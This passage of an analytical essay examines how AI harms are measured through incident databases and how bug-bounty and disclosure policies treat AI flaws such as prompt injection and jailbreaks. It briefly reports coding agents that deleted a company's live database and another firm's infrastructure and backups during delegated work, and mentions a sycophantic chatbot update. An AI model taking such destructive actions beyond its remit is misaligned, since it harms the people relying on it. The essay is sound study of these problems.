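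The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small number of people read. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reviewed the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026. The largest group was 22 scams that used faked or manipulated media, such as videos of well-known doctors recommending a miracle cream. At least nine of these came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and Atherton had been searching Balkan and other Southeastern European news for incidents the database had missed. Without those nine, the group would have had 13 incidents, about as many as each of the next three groups, which had 16, 12 and 11.

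The search filled a gap, but seven of the nine Balkan scams it found dated from 2023 or 2024, so they weren't evidence of a wave in spring 2026. Editors keep adding old events, so the totals for past years keep changing. In September 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database added a case that a local station had reported in 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. In the next roundup, Atherton counted 148 new incidents for May to July, over a third more than in the previous three months. The increase could reflect more harm, more coverage or more editing.

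*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a statistical correction that models the delay between an event and its report to reconstruct when events happened. It also uses Google search volumes to separate bursts of public attention from changes in the underlying risk. The search adjustment could overcorrect, because people may search for a harm more often when it has become more common.

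### Automatic clustering

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs every day with little human involvement.

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The OECD retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
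3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles, with preference for the highest-ranked outlets in their country.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The methodology page gives two figures for new entries per day, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. By early December 2026 the monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

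The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD chose this period to cover the peak of media interest, and it acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. Many AI stories last much longer than four days. A newspaper might report a death that a family blames on a chatbot, then a lawsuit some months later, then a settlement, and the monitor could record each as a new incident. The window therefore inflates the count most for stories that journalists keep returning to, which were already the most likely to be included.

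Duplicates can also appear within the four days. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries with the same date about the same fall in Bitcoin's price. Both attributed the fall to fears that AI would break encryption. Two more entries, from 4 and 5 December, covered responses to that threat, one by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and one by web browser makers. Someone counting entries would find four hazards where there was one piece of news.

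Of the first 17 entries on the monitor's page at that time, 11 were hazards, including general warnings about AI from Bill Gates and from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Measuring actual harm therefore requires filtering out the hazards. The other six entries came from South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, Hungary, China and Brazil. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that the bias toward English-language news is weaker in the OECD's monitor than in the volunteers' submissions.

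### How much of the news gets in

Both databases probably miss a large share even of the AI incidents that reach the news. The *RiskNet* (2026) dataset used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of these (16,197) appeared in only one report, 67% in two to 20, and roughly 3.5% in more than 20. RiskNet has its own sources and definitions, and its software may split one story into several incidents, so its total isn't directly comparable with the databases' totals. Still, volunteers who submit whatever they come across in ordinary reading would easily miss most of the incidents with only one report.

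Mengesha and colleagues infer that the databases are more likely to include sudden, novel harms to English-speaking consumers than slow and diffuse ones. They base this largely on earlier research and on how the databases gather material, because nobody has a complete list of AI harms to compare the databases with.

For some harms, other sources record more cases than news-based databases do. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 that matched US investment scams involving faked media. That year the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, or roughly 210 for every entry. The gap in victims is smaller than this ratio suggests, because one entry can describe a scam with many victims. But the FBI's complaints cover only a small share of the people defrauded.

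### Coverage by theme

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. It finds that some themes take up a growing share, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go.

A shrinking share of reports doesn't mean that a harm is becoming less common, or even that fewer articles mention it. If a theme goes from 100 of 1,000 reports to 150 of 2,000, its share falls from 10% to 7.5% even though the number of reports about it grows by half. The intermittent themes are also ambiguous, because bursts of harm and bursts of media interest would produce the same curve.

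An OECD presentation found that reported incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news, and by December 2026 the OECD said the share had fallen. Much of the growth in the monitor therefore seems to follow the growth in AI news. A falling share doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because product launches and stock market stories add to AI news without adding any opportunity for harm.

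### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to study harm to children. It covers 1,331 incidents in which an AI system plausibly harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of harm. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them (86%), the AIAAIC Repository 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. Apart from a pilot batch, two researchers independently coded each incident for the type of harm and its most direct cause, then settled their disagreements.

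They could classify the harm to the individual child in 1,219 cases:

| Harm to the child | Incidents | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and social identity | 475 | Sexualisation (316), sexual exploitation (131) |
| Psychological | 409 | Addiction or compulsive use (79), self-harm (69) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Loss of rights or freedoms |
| Physical and health | 85 | Bodily injury |
| Privacy and identity | 75 | Loss of privacy |
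| All others | 40 | |

Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of how much harm children suffer. When pupils circulate fake nude images of a classmate, parents find out, the police may investigate and a newspaper has an event to report. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up in private over months and may never lead to a specific event that a newspaper could report.

Some slow harms do get recorded, including the 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use. The researchers counted lawsuits and regulators' actions as incidents, and these probably help slow harms get reported, because a filing gives journalists a date and a named victim for a harm that had neither. If so, whether a slow harm is recorded depends a good deal on whether the victim can find a lawyer.

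The findings about causes need more caution. The team attributed 779 incidents to the way people or institutions had deployed, designed or governed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failures of the model and 59 to the handling of private data. They conclude that testing models alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children. That is fair for documented harms, but the same pattern could arise if technical failures were common and rarely made the news. Only 47 incidents involved a model inventing something. A chatbot that gives a child a wrong answer about history does not make the news, so this count is almost useless for estimating how often models invent things.

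The selection rules may have strengthened the pattern, since a report had to contain enough detail for the team to code both a harm and a cause. The coders also agreed less about causes (0.67) than about harms (0.73) in a sample of 150 incidents, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues call their findings about causes provisional.

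### Self-harm entries and self-harm conversations

Incident counts can rise even as the rate of failure falls. Mengesha and colleagues found that self-harm entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the estimated share of conversations that chatbots handled badly fell from 0.60 to 0.33.

The researchers built the estimate in five steps.

1. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
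2. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users in the US, the researchers estimated that chatbots had 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
3. They applied the 0.15% to every week and added up the results, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI had also published how often several models gave "undesired" answers in difficult conversations of this kind, partly as graphs without absolute figures. The researchers took the failure rate to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
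5. They multiplied the conversations in each month by that month's failure rate, which gave about 2.4 million badly handled conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Of the 12 entries for 2025, six describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three report safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers, and three are general accounts that cover many people. Both entries for 2024 describe individual suicides, so individual cases rose from two to six while total entries rose from two to 12. Even the smaller increase could be due to chance. If eight cases fell at random into two years, the second year would get at least six of them about one time in seven.

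One of the three general accounts concerns OpenAI's own measurement of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which the database recorded as an incident after the company published it. That entry and one about chatbot characters designed to promote harm account for most of the increase in the number of harmed people described in the entries, from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The database shows a threefold increase if one counts individual cases, sixfold if one counts entries, and at least 5,000-fold if one counts harmed people.

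The OECD's monitor exaggerates the rise in a different way. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general accounts, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

#### Testing the comparison

Most of the individual entries concern deaths, injuries or the lawsuits that followed, whereas the estimate counts conversations with a bad answer, most of which presumably did not end in physical harm. Deaths could increase while the average answer improves, for instance if the worst outcomes come from a few very long conversations with vulnerable people. We therefore can't infer from the comparison whether the risk of death per user went up or down.

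The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is also only as reliable as OpenAI's tests. The researchers did not directly observe how chatbots answered people in either year. They weighted the failure rates of OpenAI's models in those tests by the number of users in each month. They applied the same 0.15% figure throughout both years, so the tripling of relevant conversations reflects only the growth in users.

The weakest assumption is probably that ChatGPT's rates apply to every chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so more of the estimate came to depend on rates borrowed from ChatGPT. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and companion apps such as Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025, are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what they say. If other chatbots had 40% of users from August 2025 and continued to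 fail 60% of the time, and user numbers grew steadily through the year, the overall failure rate for 2025 would be about 0.44. This is well above 0.33 but still below 0.60, so the failure rate would still have fallen unless other chatbots became worse.

Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. The researchers' figures imply about 31,000 badly handled conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). With steady growth in users, the number would have reached about 150,000 a week by July 2025. By December it would have fallen back to about 29,000 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%), even with seven times as many users as in January 2024. If other chatbots had not improved, the December number would still have been about 105,000.

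On these figures, most of the bad conversations in 2025 happened before August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method would show a rise and later fall within one period as a steady change. The databases would also be slow to show such a reversal, because reports of earlier harm keep arriving after a model improves. Atherton's list of incidents added in early 2026 includes two suicides from the autumn of 2025, one of which became public through a lawsuit filed in January. A developer that judged its fixes by the number of new entries might think they had failed even if they had worked.

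### Dividing the count by use

The usual way to correct a misleading count is to divide it by some measure of use. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried this with the AI Incident Database in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company. Incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while business spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar spent fell by 91%.

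If the probability that a failure enters the database had also fallen by 91%, however, the failure rate per dollar would not have changed. Trout and colleagues expect more public attention to increase reporting and familiarity to reduce it, and they suspect the reduction is much larger. Spending is also a poor measure of use here, because most of the incidents concern consumers and the spending is by businesses.

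They then broadened both measures, adding lawsuits and company disclosures to the incidents, and user numbers and computing volume to the spending. On these broader measures, incidents rose 3.8-fold and use rose 19-fold. The ratio of incidents to use fell in nearly every version they tried with one or two of the sources removed. This shows that no single source drives the result, but the result could still reflect a bias that most of the sources share, for example if people have stopped complaining about familiar faults.

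The method works much better for self-driving cars, which have a reliable crash count. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, so the total does not depend on news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that the cars drove 57 million and 187 million miles. Crash reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Their model gives a 91% probability that exposure rose while harm per mile fell, compared with 58.6% for the same pattern in the self-harm case. The mileage is still an estimate and some crashes appear in more than one report, but the reports cover the same kind of event in both years.

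### What the news records are good for

News-based databases set a lower limit on harm, and Mengesha and colleagues think this holds for most harms even if a database contains some duplicates. A lower limit of 12 is not much help when the estimate is 4 million. Lower limits are more useful for rare and serious events with no better source. For instance, the AI Incident Database has six entries for 2024 in which facial recognition contributed to a wrongful arrest in the US. Six entries are enough to establish that the problem exists, but a rate can't be calculated because nobody systematically counts the searches that state and local police run.

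The articles also contain details that a count of incidents leaves out. Seven of the incidents in Atherton's roundup involved AI agents or coding tools that went wrong while doing delegated work. One coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database while working in its test environment, and another deleted an online course provider's infrastructure along with the snapshots that might have restored it. An engineer can learn from these accounts which permissions to restrict, even without knowing how common such accidents are. The articles can also reveal a type of failure that nobody had thought to count. Mengesha and colleagues say their own method will not do this.

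News coverage can capture harm to people who have no contact with the developer. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, in which pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so they had no conversation to flag or account to complain from, and the developer may have seen no sign of a problem in how the pupils used it.

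Anyone can check a public record. Mengesha and colleagues could reduce the OECD's 77 self-harm entries to three individual cases by reading the entries and seeing which ones repeated each other. Outsiders have no comparable way to check OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, because the conversations behind it are private.

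## What disclosure policies and bounties invite

Developers use disclosure policies to tell outsiders which reports they want. A policy states where to send a report, which types of flaw it may concern and whether the company pays for it. The types of flaw that the company agrees to consider are "in scope". Outsiders can still report other flaws, but they can't count on a reward or even a reply, so the policy begins triage before anyone sends a report.

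### The policies of 264 AI companies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering nine categories such as model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. For each company, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt files, where websites list a contact for security reports. They then checked the company's own site.

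The researchers found no channel at all for 96 companies (36%), not even an email address for security reports. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% published rules for reports but did not pay for them. The other 21 companies gave a contact address and little else. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but they point out that someone with a flaw to report would probably miss them too.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The share was much higher among model providers, at 48%. But someone who finds a flaw in an app built on another company's model may not know whose model it is, and the app's maker may be unable to change it.

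A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code through its coding agent. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host bounties for many companies, have added AI categories to their submission forms. Only seven companies with a reporting channel explicitly refused AI reports. One of them, Tripadvisor, excluded AI in 2018, which was the first mention of AI in any policy in the sample.

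### Which flaws are in scope

To find out what the 48 policies accept, the researchers searched them for AI terms and divided the relevant text into 422 passages, each with a single idea. Two researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed well (0.82 out of 1), and one of them then coded the rest. The policies named a type of AI flaw 140 times, 94 as in scope and 46 as out of scope. The table gives the counts for the main types.

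| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the attacker has no permission for | 8 | 0 |
| Theft of a model's design or weights | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning of training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept a flaw that their policy describes as a breach of a security rule, such as one customer reading another's data. They accepted such flaws in 29 of 32 mentions, but accepted problems with what AI features produce, such as harmful answers and invented facts, in only 25 of 50.

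These are small numbers, and the labels overlap. "Harmful or insecure output" covers both abusive text and output that is unsafe to pass to another program, so some of the ten acceptances may not involve abusive text. One failure can also fit two labels. If a jailbroken agent sends a stranger's files to an attacker, some companies would reject the report as a jailbreak but accept it as unauthorised access to data. A professional bug hunter knows to describe it the second way, but an ordinary user probably doesn't.

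Companies that accept reports of AI flaws generally pay for them at normal rates. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for other flaws.

### Comparing the policies with recorded incidents

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with the AI Incident Database. Of its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, 320 involved 47 of the companies in the study. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports of such problems.

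The two percentages behind the study's most striking result are hard to compare. The 41% comes from a database built from news reports, and the researchers acknowledge that it may over-represent misinformation, because people create it to attract attention and journalists cover it for political reasons. If the three problems were five times as likely as other incidents to enter the database, their true share would be about 12%. The database could also under-represent some of them, such as everyday false answers.

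Bounties may themselves widen the gap between the problems that disclosure policies cover and the incidents that become public. If outsiders report a security flaw and the company quietly fixes it, the flaw never causes an incident. A company with an excellent security bounty and no interest in content reports would therefore have mostly content problems in its public record. Its policy would look badly matched to its incidents, partly because the bounty had prevented security incidents.

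The 5% also understates how willing companies are to hear about these problems. It is a share of all 264 companies, including the 96 with no channel for reporting any flaw. That is about 13 companies, or over a quarter of the 48 that mention AI. The incidents cluster around a few large developers. OpenAI alone accounted for about a fifth of the company references and 26% of those for misinformation. A fairer comparison would weight each company's policy by its share of incidents.

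OpenAI would still have done badly on that comparison, because its policy at the time called such issues "strictly out of scope". The counts for hallucinations, one in scope and six out of scope, don't depend on the news. The gap is probably real, but nobody can tell its size from these figures.

A report that a bounty excludes may still reach the company by another route. Eight companies directed AI problems to a separate form, email address or in-app button that offered no reward. Piao and colleagues could not see what happened to those reports and suggest that future research find out which department receives them.

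### Why companies exclude model behaviour

In their policies, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrated impact as a reason for exclusions, and seven wrote that the model was behaving as expected. Five excluded problems they could not reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two wrote that they could not patch the flaw.

OpenAI, one of the two, argued that model safety issues don't suit a bounty because they are not separate flaws that engineers can fix directly. There is a good practical case for this. If a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and invents something in 1% of its answers, a bounty that covered hallucinations could receive a million valid reports a day, and engineers would learn nothing new from nearly all of them.

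Piao and colleagues reply that companies making this argument are selling products they admit they can't fix, at least not directly. An indirect fix may also be enough. OpenAI had no patch for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it could restore the previous version. Developers can also retrain a model or add a classifier, and a varied set of examples helps with both, even if no single example does.

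Meta excludes problems that researchers can't consistently reproduce. This saves staff from chasing faults they may never see, but it rules out many model failures that a reporter could describe only by their error rate. OpenAI's 2026 bounty is less strict, since it accepts prompt injections that work half the time. That threshold is still high for an attack that someone can easily repeat, because an injection that works on 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20.

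Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. This makes sense in ordinary security, where an attacker who can harm only himself is not much of a threat, and for a user who tricks a chatbot into swearing. But if a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the harm happens in the user's own session. And if a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the harm falls on other people.

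In the companies' favour, the researchers offer the analogy that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. They recommend that companies follow trends in content problems through separate safety reports and by monitoring use, and they don't argue that bounties should cover these problems. This approach seems right for common failures, since a bounty rewards skill in finding something unusual, and a company mostly needs to know how often a common failure happens.

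### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for

Companies revise these rules often. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, and the largest developers have changed their programs since then.

| Program | Pays for | Leaves out | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty, March 2026 | Prompt injection and other harmful acts by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks, and breaches of content policy without demonstrated harm | $7,500 |
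| Google's AI program, October 2025 | Harmful actions, theft of private data or models, help with phishing | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other content problems | $30,000 |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | New jailbreaks that unlock a fixed set of harmful biological answers | Jailbreaks that don't unlock those answers | $35,000 |

In August 2025 OpenAI was among the companies that offered only a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI problems. Its safety bounty now pays for reports of some of these problems, but two of its three main categories protect the company's own assets and systems. One covers leaks of proprietary information, including model outputs that reveal details of the model's reasoning. The other covers ways to evade bans, fake the signs that an account can be trusted, or get past controls on automated use. Jailbreaks don't qualify if they only produce, for example, rude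 language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for more dangerous content, such as biological threats, and researchers have to apply to take part.

Google's older program for abuse shows more clearly which reports a bounty rewards. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A technique for posting large numbers of fake Google Maps reviews without detection qualifies for a reward, but a report that a particular restaurant seems to have fake reviews does not. Google pays for the technique because its engineers can build a defence against it. This excludes the kind of report that the restaurant's customers could make, though they are more likely to notice the harm.

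Those rules set rewards from $100 to $13,337 based on an attack's probability and impact. For AI products, they covered hidden prompt injections that change something in a victim's account, and the extraction of sensitive training data. They also covered model theft, but only if the attacker recovered the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Jailbreaks, false answers and copyright problems were out of scope, and Google directed people to report content through a separate channel.

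In October 2025 Google launched a separate bounty program for AI. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that it doesn't cover hallucinations and similar content issues either, and that Google had already paid over $430,000 for reports on AI products in about two years. According to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, the basic reward is up to $20,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker make a flagship product take harmful actions, and bonuses for quality and novelty can raise it to $30,000. The limit is $15,000 for flaws that allow theft of sensitive data and $5,000 for flaws that allow theft of a model.

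Anthropic is unusual in paying large sums for jailbreaks. Its *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many topics, in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. The company raised the limit to $25,000 in May 2025, when its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited people to attack a new version of the classifiers that guard against questions about such weapons. Participants tested these defences before release, so Anthropic could use their findings to improve the whole system instead of blocking individual prompts.

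A more recent version pays up to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. The program accepts people by application or invitation and requires relevant experience and a signed non-disclosure agreement. The findings therefore come from a small group of specialists and may never become public. Anthropic also welcomes unpaid reports on any safety concern about its models, but a researcher who needs the money has a strong reason to work on biology.

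The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares the safety practices of AI companies, looked at seven developers in July 2025 and found no bounty for model flaws at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta's bounty program covered only privacy and security.

None of the three programs in the table would normally pay someone who showed that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. OpenAI might consider such a report case by case, but only if the researcher could suggest discrete steps to fix the problem. The work would require many trials and probably a doctor's help, so it would be at least as expensive as looking for a prompt injection.

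### How outsiders' findings differ from insiders'

A narrow scope would matter less if a company's own staff found whatever outsiders missed. The best evidence on how the two groups differ comes from web browsers, whose makers keep detailed public records of security flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 about Firefox from 2012 to 2022. It uses email addresses, labels and comments to separate reports by staff from those by outsiders, then looks for flaws that attackers had used.

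The clearest difference is in which version of the browser a flaw affects. Ordinary people use the stable releases, while the users of development releases are mostly testers and bug hunters.

| | Chromium reports | Share in stable releases | Firefox reports | Share in stable releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 12,221 | 79% | 1,837 | 58% |
| Staff | 13,137 | 50% | 4,229 | 46% |
| Flaws attackers used | 37 | 100% | 18 | 89% |

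Staff and outsiders also found different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, staff most often reported out-of-bounds errors, in which the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it (32.5% of their reports). Outsiders most often reported errors in which the program uses memory it has already freed. Some of this difference comes from the releases each group tested, because out-of-bounds errors were the most common type for both groups in stable releases. But even in stable releases, the two groups' reports differed significantly in severity, type of error and the part of the browser affected.

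The researchers conclude that bounties add to what internal teams find, and the figures support them. A company that relied only on bounties or only on its internal team would get a distorted picture of its flaws. The same is probably true of AI developers, though few publish a comparable list of what their staff have found.

Outsiders' reports also differed from the flaws that attackers used. In Chromium, 71% of the flaws that attackers used were rated high severity, compared with 45% of those that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 63% were rated critical, compared with 26%. Relatively few outside reports concerned XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers used most often. Few attacks are known, as Atefi and colleagues acknowledge, and staff may rate a flaw as more severe once they know someone has used it. The researchers still recommend that bounties direct hunters towards the kinds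 of flaw that attackers prefer.

Bug hunters also spend effort on flaws that others have already reported. In each browser's stable releases, about 9% of flaws received a second, independent report. These repeats clustered in the first days after the original report, while other flaws stayed hidden for a long time, which suggests a limited pool of easy flaws. In Chromium, people rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than moderate or high-severity ones. A capture-recapture estimate based on these overlaps would therefore put the number of remaining flaws too low.

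AI models now find security flaws too. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

### When reports outnumber the people who read them

Somebody has to read each report, and AI has made reports much easier to write. Curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after its maintainers received too many worthless machine-written reports. Other bounty programs have kept their rewards but added conditions. Piao and colleagues found two companies with rules on bug hunters' use of AI. One requires people to disclose whether AI helped write the report. OpenAI's 50% threshold and Anthropic's entry requirements also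 keep down the number of reports, though that may not be their main purpose.

Better models have since made the reports more accurate, but this doesn't solve the problem of volume. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes how the reports maintainers received from language models went from mostly junk to high quality. On one benchmark, models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Somebody has to write and test a patch for each true report, whereas staff can close a false one once they recognize that it's false.

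The best-documented backlog comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives partners access to its models to find flaws in important software. The company also scans open-source projects and reports flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), Claude models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, without outside review. Of the 5,087 reported in total, maintainers had responded to 3,635 and patched 629.

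Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the rate, yet reports have outpaced patches. Coopersmith (2026) writes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches in May. By November, the share of flaws with a patch had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had risen from 1,499 to 4,458.

The security company VulnCheck gives a much harsher account. Its researcher Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says Garrity found 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms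 Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes between September and November.

The count of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's own count of patches on the same date was almost three times as high, and VulnCheck had itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the models to find a flaw in its own products and quietly patches it, the fix doesn't appear there.

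VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates from two to 1,670. Garrity takes it as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings. The rise is therefore evidence for a different criticism, that the company had been counting some flaws twice.

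His point about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 published by early November, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. These results and Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for confirmed findings could both be accurate, because curl is only one project and Anthropic's figure covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed. That figure also counts a bug as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. Curl's results are closer to what a maintainer experiences.

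Anthropic responded to the bottleneck with OSS Scanner, a service that provides free scans to projects that join. Maintainers sort the results themselves, so triage moves from Anthropic's contractors to the people who also have to write the patches. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

There are more valid reports than anyone can handle, so the order in which they are handled largely determines which flaws get fixed. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings, but it also considers how many reports a project already has, so a flaw in an overloaded project may wait longer than an equally serious one elsewhere.

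It is hard to know how much harm the backlog does. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Atefi and colleagues argue that a report is worth little if no attacker would have found the flaw, and by that standard many of these reports may have prevented no attacks. But the 442 are flaws that became public, most within the past few months, and attackers could still find the thousands that remain unpatched. Maintainers will also have less time to deal with new flaws once Anthropic shortens its disclosure deadlines in January 2027.

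## Whether publicity speeds repair

Publicity may lead an overloaded maintainer to fix a flaw sooner, but individual cases can't establish whether it does. If a company fixes a flaw a week after a newspaper reports it, its engineers may have been about to fix it anyway. Better evidence comes from comparing public flaws with secret ones, or companies that critics named with companies they didn't. Few researchers have made such comparisons for AI, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software.

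### Patches before and after publication

In the early 2000s, some people who found security flaws published them immediately, while others reported them to CERT/CC, which kept them private for a period so the vendor could prepare a patch. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used this difference to study how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Some flaws were reported privately but became public before the vendor had a patch, so the same flaw could provide evidence about patching both before and after disclosure.

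Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch at any given moment. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Closed-source vendors were slower than open-source ones, and vendors in general were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers think this might be because CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors and gave them useful analysis of the flaws. These are differences in overall speed, so they don't show which vendors publicity affected least.

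Nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Researchers may have published some flaws because the vendor had ignored a private report. The public flaws would then include the ones vendors least wanted to fix, and publicity would look less effective than it was. The bias could also go the other way if people tended to publish flaws that were easy to fix.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, re-analysed data covering 2001 to 2003 that the same research group had released. In the raw data, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The post's explanation is that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed those first. After allowing for severity, year and type of vendor, it estimated that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure. A revised model raised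 the estimate to 63%.

The blog's interpretation of its model seems to be backwards. The model, a Cox regression, estimates how likely a patch is on each day that a flaw remains unpatched, so a higher number means a faster patch. If the variable is labelled correctly, the blog's figure of 1.35 for private disclosure means that vendors patched privately disclosed flaws sooner, which agrees with the raw data and contradicts the original study. The effect is also unstable across years. For a flaw of average severity, the blog's coefficients imply that a patch was 2.8 times as likely on a given day under private disclosure in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002 and only 0.7 times as likely in 2003. The model also estimates that small vendors were about 19% less likely than others to release a patch on a given day.

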